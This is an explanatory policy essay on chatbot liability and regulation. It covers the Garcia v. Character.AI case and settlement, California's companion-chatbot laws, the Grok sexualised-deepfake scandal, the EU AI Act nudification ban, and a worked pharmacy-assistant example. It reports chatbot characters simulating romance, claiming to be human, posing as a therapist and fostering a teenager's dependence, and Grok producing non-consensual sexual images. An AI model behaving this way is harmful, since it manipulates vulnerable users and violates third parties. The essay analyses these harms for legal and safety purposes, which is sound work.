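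Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it did not check ages, had no proper way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

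This line works well for the missing age check, which has nothing to do with what any character says. It is less convincing for the mannerisms, because "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of what the character says. A later court would need a firmer line, because designers influence nearly everything a language model writes, and a lawyer could probably restate almost any complaint about a character's words as a complaint about its training.

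#### Foreseeable risk

The negligence claims depended on whether the company owed Sewell a duty of care. Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital may. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical custody of her son, and the judge found no legal authority for treating control over the chatbot as a substitute for custody.

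But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", if they are in a position to control it. Garcia's complaint alleged repeatedly that the defendants knew of such risks. It said, for instance, that in 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text. The duty requires only that the general kind of risk was foreseeable, so the warning did not have to be specifically about teenagers falling in love with characters. Conway concluded that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

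She did not mention misuse in her reasoning, and she did not need to, because a company that creates a foreseeable risk has to take precautions whether the danger comes from correct or incorrect use of its product.

#### What the judge did not decide about speech

The defendants mainly argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she thought it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. It had mostly compared its characters to those in video games, without showing how the two were alike.

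The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She did not rule that chatbots have no protection, and the company could have raised the argument again later. The free-speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The law professor Eric Goldman thought she was clearly uncomfortable with the question (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

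The critics have considerable precedent on their side. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the think tank AEI, discusses Character.AI's argument that courts have consistently dismissed similar suits against media companies, even where a minor's suicide allegedly followed from the speech. But the older cases may be a poor guide to claims about a chatbot's memory or simulated affection, because a book or film does not answer a particular child, remember what he said last week or tell him that it loves him.

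### The settlement

The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. ABC 17 News reported that the agreement covered the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

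Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling on products or speech. The settlement is not an admission of liability, since companies also settle cases they expect to win.

### A voluntary limit and a bankruptcy

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit each week. After the ban, they could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company checked ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona.

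The gradual reduction was sensible, because suddenly removing a character that a teenager depends on could itself do harm.

The company took these steps voluntarily and called them "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026)). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were incomplete and a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

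In early December a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep high safety standards and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

### California's companion-chatbot laws

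A law would bind the new owner as well as the old one. California's first law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

This is a test of what a product can do, close to the "capability test" that BSA accused the European Commission of adopting for high-risk systems. A company cannot avoid it by saying that its chatbot is not meant for companionship. The law has three exclusions:

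- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance
- video game bots that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

The garden centre's chatbot would normally fall under the first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that general assistants are harder to place because people use them for both work and company.

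SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator *knows* that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

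The weakness is the word "knows", since a company that never asks about age has fewer duties. California changed this in September 2026 with a second law, SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). A ban in the terms of service would probably not be enough. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) explain that operators will have to follow separate state regulations when a phone or app store cannot supply a user's age. The current draft of those regulations, they say, rejects both self-declared ages and age limits in the terms. They also expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

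#### A list of foreseeable harms

Many of the new law's rules correspond closely to Garcia's allegations:

| Allegation in *Garcia* | Rule for child users from July 2027 |
|---|---|
| A character declared its love | Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest |
| Characters insisted they were real | Take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
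| A character posed as a licensed therapist | Take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device |
| Sewell could not go a day without the character | Limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| The app did not check ages | Determine ages or protect everyone |

Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from confiding in a suitable adult. Memory of past conversations is off by default, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Garcia (2025) had objected in Senate testimony to a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

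Once the legislature has written such a list, a company can no longer argue that a child's romance with a chatbot was unforeseeable or that it broke the terms of service. The law also changes the product's purpose for children, because a chatbot that may not encourage emotional reliance can hardly serve as a companion.

The law also requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, because no list can cover everything. They must look for any "reasonably foreseeable" risk of certain harms to children and take reasonable measures against those they find. By 2028 they must also test whether representative children and parents can find and use the safety features, much as device makers test their controls.

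The law has some gaps. It covers severe psychological harm only if a "reasonable child" would foreseeably suffer it, though physical harm, which would include suicide, has no such condition. A company might argue that a child with an existing mood disorder is not the right standard, whereas device makers would include that child among their users. Companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including Character.AI, need no independent audit until 2032. The new law also removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. As the two laws are worded, operators seem to have no duty to give children break reminders during those six months.

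Colorado also passed a law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

### Objections to the new rules

#### Free expression

If a chatbot's output is speech, parts of Adam's Law may be unconstitutional. The rules on romance and flattery are the most open to challenge because they concern what the chatbot says. Limits on hours and a switch for notifications apply whatever the conversation is about, so they should be easier to defend. Under the law's terms, if a court struck down one part, the rest would remain in force.

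#### Age checks

Age checks also affect adults, and they are sometimes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about Character.AI's system as soon as the company announced it, and nobody seems to have published the system's error rates.

Suppose a service has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are under 18. If its age check recognised 90% of the children and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would miss 200,000 children and flag 900,000 adults. One in three people flagged would be an adult, who might then have to scan their face or show an identity document to a company that could later go bankrupt. This worry is realistic because Character.AI is itself being sold, and adults' chat histories will go to the buyer with their accounts.

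California's approach somewhat reduces the loss of privacy. Phones and app stores will pass on only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, and the draft regulations allow cryptographic checks that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. An operator can also skip the checks and apply the protections for minors to everyone, but then adults lose romantic role-play and are subject to the daily limit unless the operator knows they are adults.

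Children whom the age check misses are a bigger problem. If a service excludes minors, Adam's Law requires little of it beyond the age check, so a child who gets through gets the adult version without the child protections. A careful company would therefore keep some safeguards for all users, such as characters that drop their role when a user is in distress.

#### Moving to other services

Teenagers who lose access to their characters may look for them elsewhere. Ambrose (2026), who writes for a technology policy think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans work poorly and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adam's Law contains a good deal of both, and it lets operators admit children if the operators protect them.

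Some teenagers plausibly moved to other apps after November 2025, but no study seems to have measured how many did or whether they were worse off. The risk of such moves is greatest when one company acts alone, because its competitors can stay as they are. This is one reason to prefer legal duties to voluntary promises, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) does. A state law covers every operator that serves users in that state, though it will be hard to enforce against a small foreign app.

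McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have been trying to word state rules to exclude some of their key products. Such exemptions could recreate the problem. If a state regulated companion apps but exempted general assistants, a teenager could ask an assistant to play the same character.

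## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban that followed

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which also works inside his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a Grok function that could alter photos of real people. Many used it to digitally undress women and children or show them in sexual positions, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Grok users made these sexualised images on purpose, and the images harmed other people. A woman whose photo was altered may never have used Grok, so no warning or instruction could have protected her. The EU responded by banning AI systems that make such images. Under the ban, a company's right to offer a product can depend on how well it planned for foreseeable misuse.

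### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. At that rate, Grok would have posted about 3 million sexualised images over the 11 days, or 190 a minute. The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 sexualised images showed children.

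The New York Times estimated a lower figure, 1.8 million, or at least 41% of the posts, in an article included in a record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). But the newspaper counted only images of women and covered nine days, so the two results are compatible.

A sample of 20,000 is large enough that chance would shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 sampled images. Chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and the AI classifier may also have misclassified some images.

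The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. The CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the group did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some clearly had, since Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini.

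The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of non-consensual nudes, and some of the 23,000 images of children may fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed somebody naked without consent, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

### What X and xAI did about it

In early January, X's Safety account announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Pak'nSave had also blamed its users when its recipe bot suggested a recipe for poison gas. X had a better case for blaming users, because they meant to make these images of other people. But X had supplied the tool and published the results, and its statement addressed neither fact.

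Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the company then limited the function to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. Particle.news also reports that the company blocked the function in places where it was illegal and banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

Charging for the function reduced the number of people who could misuse it and perhaps made them easier to identify, but paying customers could still misuse it. The technical restrictions were a protective measure, as device makers use the term. xAI added them 16 days after launch, so it could probably have included some of them at launch. This makes it hard to call the users' conduct abnormal use, which covers only deliberate acts beyond the maker's reasonable control.

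X was slower to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image at its direct web address. The restrictions on Grok may have been incomplete too. In June, Soares (2026) wrote in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

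### Whether X could have foreseen it

Apps that undress people in photos were already common, so anyone launching a photo editor for millions of users could have predicted this misuse. X also had a legal duty to look for such problems, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them.

X has published three of these annual reports, and none mentions Grok as a risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that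 year.

Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence for those motives is weaker than the evidence that X failed to assess the risk. The motives hardly matter to whether the misuse was foreseeable, because a company that had asked whether people would use Grok to make sexualised images would quickly have found that they would.

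### The investigations so far

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, according to the New York Times. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation on 14 October, along with X's first quarterly report on hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) focused on Ofcom's continuing concerns about that content.

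The European Commission also began investigating X under the DSA in January, and X faces a separate investigation under EU data protection law. As of 3 December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the DSA case. Nearly a year after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission seems to have decided whether X broke the law.

### Why the EU added a ban

The DSA applies to Grok because Grok operates inside a very large platform. Seck and Maier (2026) point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that it does not cover standalone nudification apps. The AI Act required companies to label deepfakes, but a label does little to help someone whose fake nude image is circulating at school. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendments, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until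 now".

The European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July. The regulation added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, and both have applied since 2 December. Unlike the Act's duties on foreseeable misuse, the bans apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

### Which images the bans cover

Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Under Recital 12, intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. "Realistic" refers to how credibly the system depicts the person, so a lifelike nude of a real woman walking on the moon would count.

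For an adult who has not consented, the ban works out like this:

| What someone does with a photo | Covered by point (ba)? |
|---|---|
| Replaces the clothes with a realistic naked body | Yes |
| Replaces the clothes with a bikini | No, if the intimate parts stay covered |
| Turns the person into an obviously unrealistic nude cartoon | No |
| Brightens a photo in which the person is already naked | No |
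| Makes an existing nude more explicit | Yes |

Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, so Seck and Maier warn that the ban would miss many of the images that caused the scandal. The CCDH's categories do not show how many.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It applies even if the material is wholly synthetic and shows no real child. The only exception is for people who have a "without right" defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime. Recital 13 says this exception can include legitimate tests of whether a system complies with the ban. A company should check national law before it runs such tests, because they may produce illegal images.

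### When a provider breaks the law

A provider is in breach if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. If the system has some other purpose, the provider is in breach only if all of the following are true:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or functions make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- users can get it without "significant technical modification"
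- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

#### Foreseeable and reproducible

The Act's general definition of foreseeable misuse concerns how people behave, but under the ban the provider must first foresee what the system can produce. Any capable photo-editing system that has learned what naked bodies look like will probably meet this condition.

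"Reproducible" is a new requirement that neither the article nor the recitals define. It plausibly means that people can get such material repeatedly by making similar requests. It can hardly mean that the system must make the same picture twice, because image models usually generate a new one each time.

Suppose one image editor produces a banned image in one of every three attempts at a certain kind of request. Anyone who learns this can get such an image within a few attempts, so the outcome is clearly reproducible. A second editor produces one in every 10,000 attempts, with no pattern, so no user could count on getting one. But if people made a million attempts a day, the second editor would produce 100 banned images a day. A regulator might clear the second editor if it looked at individual users, but might not if it looked at the whole service.

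Despite this ambiguity, reproducibility is a useful addition. Requiring it excludes results that nobody can repeat, whereas the Johner Institute's rule treats misuse as foreseeable after a single occurrence. The regulator can also check it, because testers can make the same kind of request many times and count the failures.

#### Significant technical modification

This condition separates what a product does from what somebody can modify it to do. Rewording a request doesn't modify the product, but retraining the model on thousands of pornographic pictures is probably a significant modification. People will dispute cases in between, such as turning off a safety filter that any user can disable in the settings. It would be odd to call that significant, since the maker provided the setting.

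#### Reasonable and adequate safeguards

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, including removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The provider does not have to use all of them, but its measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material.

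A company therefore can't defend an ineffective filter by pointing out that its competitors' filters are ineffective too. The word "demonstrably" also means that the company should have test results to show a regulator.

The recital is softer than the article, which calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Sufficiently reducing a risk could still leave some failures, and a court would have to decide how many are compatible with reliable prevention. The answer seems unlikely to be zero, because the lawmakers would then have had no reason to require a way of correcting misuse.

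The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including predictable attempts to get around them. A filter that catches only openly stated requests would not be enough, since people who want to undress a colleague in an image have an obvious reason to disguise the request.

#### Correcting misuse

A provider also has to act when it sees misuse or hears about it. Device makers also have to deal with problems after a product goes on sale, but an AI company that runs its system online can see which requests got through and change the system for everyone the same day. Recital 12 suggests that such companies could track and report methods of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

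The regulation sets no deadline for a correction. xAI took 11 days to introduce its first restriction and 16 to add technical ones, while Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. That delay would be hard to defend as adequate correction, especially as switching off the function for a few days would have been a minor inconvenience to users.

It is less clear whether a provider must also delete images its system has already made. The duty to "correct" seems to apply mainly to the system and its misuse, although the recital's list of safeguards includes a way for people to report content and have the company act on it. The DSA already requires social networks to remove illegal content once they know about it.

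### Three systems under the test

#### A dedicated "nudifier" app

Suppose an app advertises that it can show what anyone looks like without clothes. Its purpose is to make the banned images, so the quality of its filters is irrelevant. A term requiring users to have permission would not help the developer, who has invited people through the advertisement to upload photos of anyone.

An app for making intimate images of consenting adults can still be legal. Under Recital 12, such an app should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. An "I have permission" checkbox would be weak evidence, because an uploader without permission could tick it just as easily. Verifying the depicted person's identity and asking them directly would provide stronger evidence. Seck and Maier warn that such checks carry privacy risks, particularly for sex workers, who may have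 good reason not to give an app their real name.

#### A general image editor whose filters sometimes fail

Suppose a company sells an editor for holiday photos. Each day, users make 2,000 attempts to undress someone in a photo, and the filters stop 99% of them, so 20 succeed.

Twenty images a day could be a breach even with a 99% success rate, depending on the pattern of failures and the company's response. If the 20 failures have nothing in common and similar editors do no better, the company has a good defence. If all 20 come from one kind of request that always works, the outcome is reproducible and the company needs to fix it. A company that fixed the weakness a day after learning of it would be in a much stronger position than one that had known for a month.

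The early January version of Grok's editor would probably have failed this test to the extent that it produced realistic nudes of identifiable people. Users were getting thousands of sexualised images an hour without modifying anything, and the main technical restrictions came later. The ban does not apply to what happened in January, but it would apply if Grok did the same today.

#### An open-weight model altered by others

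A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and change it. Suppose a developer releases an image model this way with sensible safeguards, and a stranger retrains it to make nudes of real people and offers it as an app. The stranger is then the provider of a new system whose purpose is illegal. The original developer should not be liable, because the stranger had to modify the model significantly.

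The developer would have more to worry about if the model made such images as soon as somebody installed it, because the developer could not then blame the stranger's changes. A developer who publishes only a model might argue that the ban covers AI systems, not models, but one who also supplies a program for running it would struggle to argue this.

Correction is the hardest part for open-weight models. xAI could restrict Grok for every user at once, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have already copied. Under Recital 12, corrective measures are judged in light of how the provider released the system. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one, but people who want the old one will keep it. Because developers can do so little after release, it seems reasonable to expect them to test more beforehand.

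### People who use these systems

Deployers, as the Act defines them, break the law only if they use a system to make banned material on purpose. An advertising agency that edits landscapes with a badly protected tool is not in breach, and neither is one that gets a nude by accident. An agency that deliberately makes nudes of a rival's director is in breach, even if it had to get around good safeguards.

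The Act bars businesses and professionals from intentionally creating such content without consent. Soares describes the rules as applying to "users", but the Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. The ban therefore probably does not cover a teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo, or most of the people who misused Grok.

Other laws may cover them. Recital 15 leaves room for prosecution under criminal law, and recital 16 preserves victims' rights to sue under national law. An EU directive on violence against women, which takes effect in 2027, will require every member state to criminalise creating such material and then making it accessible to the public. That wording would not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

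### Critics of the ban

#### Would it punish companies for other people's tricks?

While the EU was still negotiating the ban, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, supported it in their policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (2026). But they thought no company could guarantee that nobody would ever get past its safeguards, so they wanted to hold providers liable only for inadequate safeguards. They also wanted to exempt a model's maker if somebody else removed the model's protections.

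The final text largely follows this advice but is narrower on consent. The advice would have required most apps that edit pictures of real people to get those people's permission, while the regulation limits this to systems intended for intimate material. That seems sensible, because otherwise someone brightening a wedding photo might need permission from every guest.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, was more critical. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with several other organisations, it argued that a company should not be liable simply because others can misuse its general-purpose system. The regulation addresses most of this objection, because a provider with adequate safeguards is not in breach when somebody defeats them. EDRi acknowledged that the final wording is meant to draw this distinction but remained cautious about how it would work.

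#### Would companies block too much?

EDRi also expects the ban to encourage companies to filter too much, which could affect sex workers, sexual health information and consensual adult content. However, recital 14 describes the bans as "closely tailored", and the recitals exempt medical uses, artistic nudes that do not realistically depict an identifiable person, and anything to which the person depicted has explicitly consented.

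EDRi still has a good point, because these exemptions limit what the law bans, not what companies' filters block. A company risks a large fine for letting a banned image through, but the ban sets no penalty for refusing to illustrate a leaflet on breast cancer. If the holiday-photo editor handled a million lawful edits a day and wrongly blocked 1% of them, it would refuse 10,000 lawful edits to stop about 2,000 attempts at abuse. Most of those users could probably try again with another photo, but a company that makes medical pictures could not.

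#### What counts as adequate?

Seck and Maier criticised earlier drafts for requiring "effective" safeguards without explaining what would be sufficient. They wanted companies to publish detailed explanations that independent experts could test. The final recital is more informative, but it contains no failure rate and does not require companies to publish their explanations. What counts as "state of the art" also changes as filters improve, so a system that complies today may not comply next year.

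Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that most AI providers already had similar protections and would face minimal costs. This is reassuring about large companies but less helpful to a small developer wondering whether its 99% filter is good enough. The requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system should help such a developer.

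Companies could meet a fixed percentage by choosing easy tests, and a rate that is fine for an editor with 1,000 users might be terrible for one with 80 million. The Commission could instead describe what a good test looks like and which kinds of failure a provider must fix at once.

#### Does it protect the right people?

Other critics find the ban too narrow. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told Soares that requiring an identifiable person raises the threshold for protecting victims. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, gave the example of AI-made pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs. Such a picture can be a serious violation for the woman, but it shows none of the body parts in recital 12. Companies would find it very hard to follow a ban on everything somebody might find intimate, so this gap may be better left to privacy law.

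Semenzin also wants whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. The regulation partly does this, since apps for intimate images are expected to demonstrate consent, but it sets no general rule on the burden of proof in court.

#### Was it the right procedure?

EDRi objected that the EU had rushed the ban into a package meant to simplify the AI Act. Article 112 of the Act already provided for a yearly review of the prohibited practices, with a chance to consult the people affected. In a joint paper, EDRi and its partners asked the Parliament to reject the whole package, mainly because it delayed and weakened other safeguards. AlgorithmWatch signed the paper, although it had supported the ban two months earlier.

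Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes how child-protection groups used the package to press for a ban on tools that people often misuse to exploit and extort children. A separate proposal would almost certainly have taken longer, but a proper consultation might have improved some of the wording that now needs explanation, such as "reproducible".

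### The draft guidelines

The Commission opened that consultation only on the day the ban took effect, when it published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before they know the final interpretation.

The new guidelines will complement earlier ones on prohibited practices, which the European Commission describes as non-binding. A company that followed the guidelines could therefore still lose in court, but it would have a strong argument that its safeguards were reasonable.

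### Who will enforce the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €700 million, but a nudifier app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000. Its owner might treat that as a business expense, so it matters more that authorities can take the app off the market.

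Some member states are not ready to enforce the ban. Soares reported that in June only eight had designated an authority, and most of those authorities had limited powers until their national parliaments passed laws. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

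The Commission can partly make up for this by targeting the services where people find the apps. On 2 December it used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudifiers spreading. An app whose owner is hard to trace will have few customers if the main app stores and search engines exclude it.

The Commission's AI Office would handle Grok because it supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms. Recital 32 makes the platform's yearly DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. X has left Grok out of all three of its reports, so the AI Office would have to start by asking for an assessment that X should already have made.

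## Drawing the boundary for one product: a worked example

Fennick Pharmacy is an invented chain with 150 shops in Ireland, and all its figures are invented too. It plans to add an assistant to its app. The assistant will run on a general-purpose model from a large AI company, and customers will be able to type whatever they like. Fennick expects 2 million conversations a year.

The chain has to decide which uses it intends, which misuse it should foresee and how much of that misuse it must prevent. It works through six steps:

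1. State the purpose and the users.
2. Collect predictable requests.
3. Sort them.
4. Estimate how often each kind will occur and how bad the result could be.
5. Choose controls and test them.
6. Set rules for revising the analysis.

A device maker would recognise these steps, but Fennick depends much more on evidence about what people actually ask.

### The purpose and the users

Fennick defines the assistant's purpose narrowly, because a purpose such as "help with your health" would cover almost anything a customer might type. The assistant will tell customers about their orders and prescriptions, the shops' stock and opening hours, and what the official leaflet says about a medicine. It will not diagnose illnesses or decide what dose a particular customer should take, which remains a pharmacist's job.

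The marketing department has to respect this statement too, because a slogan such as "your pharmacist, day and night" would undo it. If the assistant calculated personal doses, it might count as a medical device under EU law, which could make it high-risk under the AI Act.

Most users will be adults who collect a regular prescription, but some will ask on someone else's behalf. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, between 3% and 11% of the health conversations women had were about a dependant. Fennick's assistant could therefore have a mother's record open when she asks about her son's antibiotics.

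Many customers will also write when the shops are closed, so telling them to ask their pharmacist won't be much help at the time. In the United States, seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place before 8am or after 5pm, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026).

### Where to find predictable requests

Fennick's cheapest source is its counter and phone staff, who have heard customers' questions for years. But customers may type things into an app that they would be embarrassed to say in a shop.

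**Incident databases** record what has gone wrong elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, for example, has reports on Tessa and on the car dealer's chatbot. But they contain only what somebody noticed and published. A customer who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice and recovers at home will probably never appear in one. The reports also don't include how many similar conversations went well.

**Studies of real conversations** fill part of that gap. In the best known, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. The study groups health with fitness, beauty and self-care, so Fennick can learn from it that such questions are common but not that people ask about double doses. It also covers only consumer plans, and the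 researchers did not read any messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A 2026 study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that fixed lists of topics hide local needs, including health.

Anthropic's system for studying conversations draws its categories from the conversations themselves rather than from a fixed list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and the model then writes a title and description for each group. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a tiny group might identify someone. This also removes the rare requests that a pharmacy most needs to know about. The published results leave out business customers too, so they miss products like Fennick's.

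Fennick could build a similar tool for its own conversations. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost Anthropic about $49, so analysing all 2 million of Fennick's would cost roughly $1,000 at the same rate. Fennick would need a separate search for rare but dangerous messages.

Studies that focus on health are more useful. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant into 12 main kinds of request. Roughly one in five conversations concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions. But as *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs* points out, the study doesn't show what people did after asking. This matters because a customer comes to harm by taking a tablet rather than by asking about it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined the opening question of 50 random conversations on each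 topic and found people asking about medicine doses.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model grade ChatGPT's answers in 15,555 health conversations. It rated about one in five conversations high-risk, and unsafe advice on medicines or doses was a recurring fault. When the model regraded the same answers with access to what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Painkiller advice that suits most adults, for example, may be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer.

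These figures are a rough guide at best, because the users were paid volunteers from an online work platform, some of the conversations date from 2022, and the grader was not a doctor and measured risk rather than actual injuries. But the effect of background information matters a lot to Fennick because it already knows what else its customers take.

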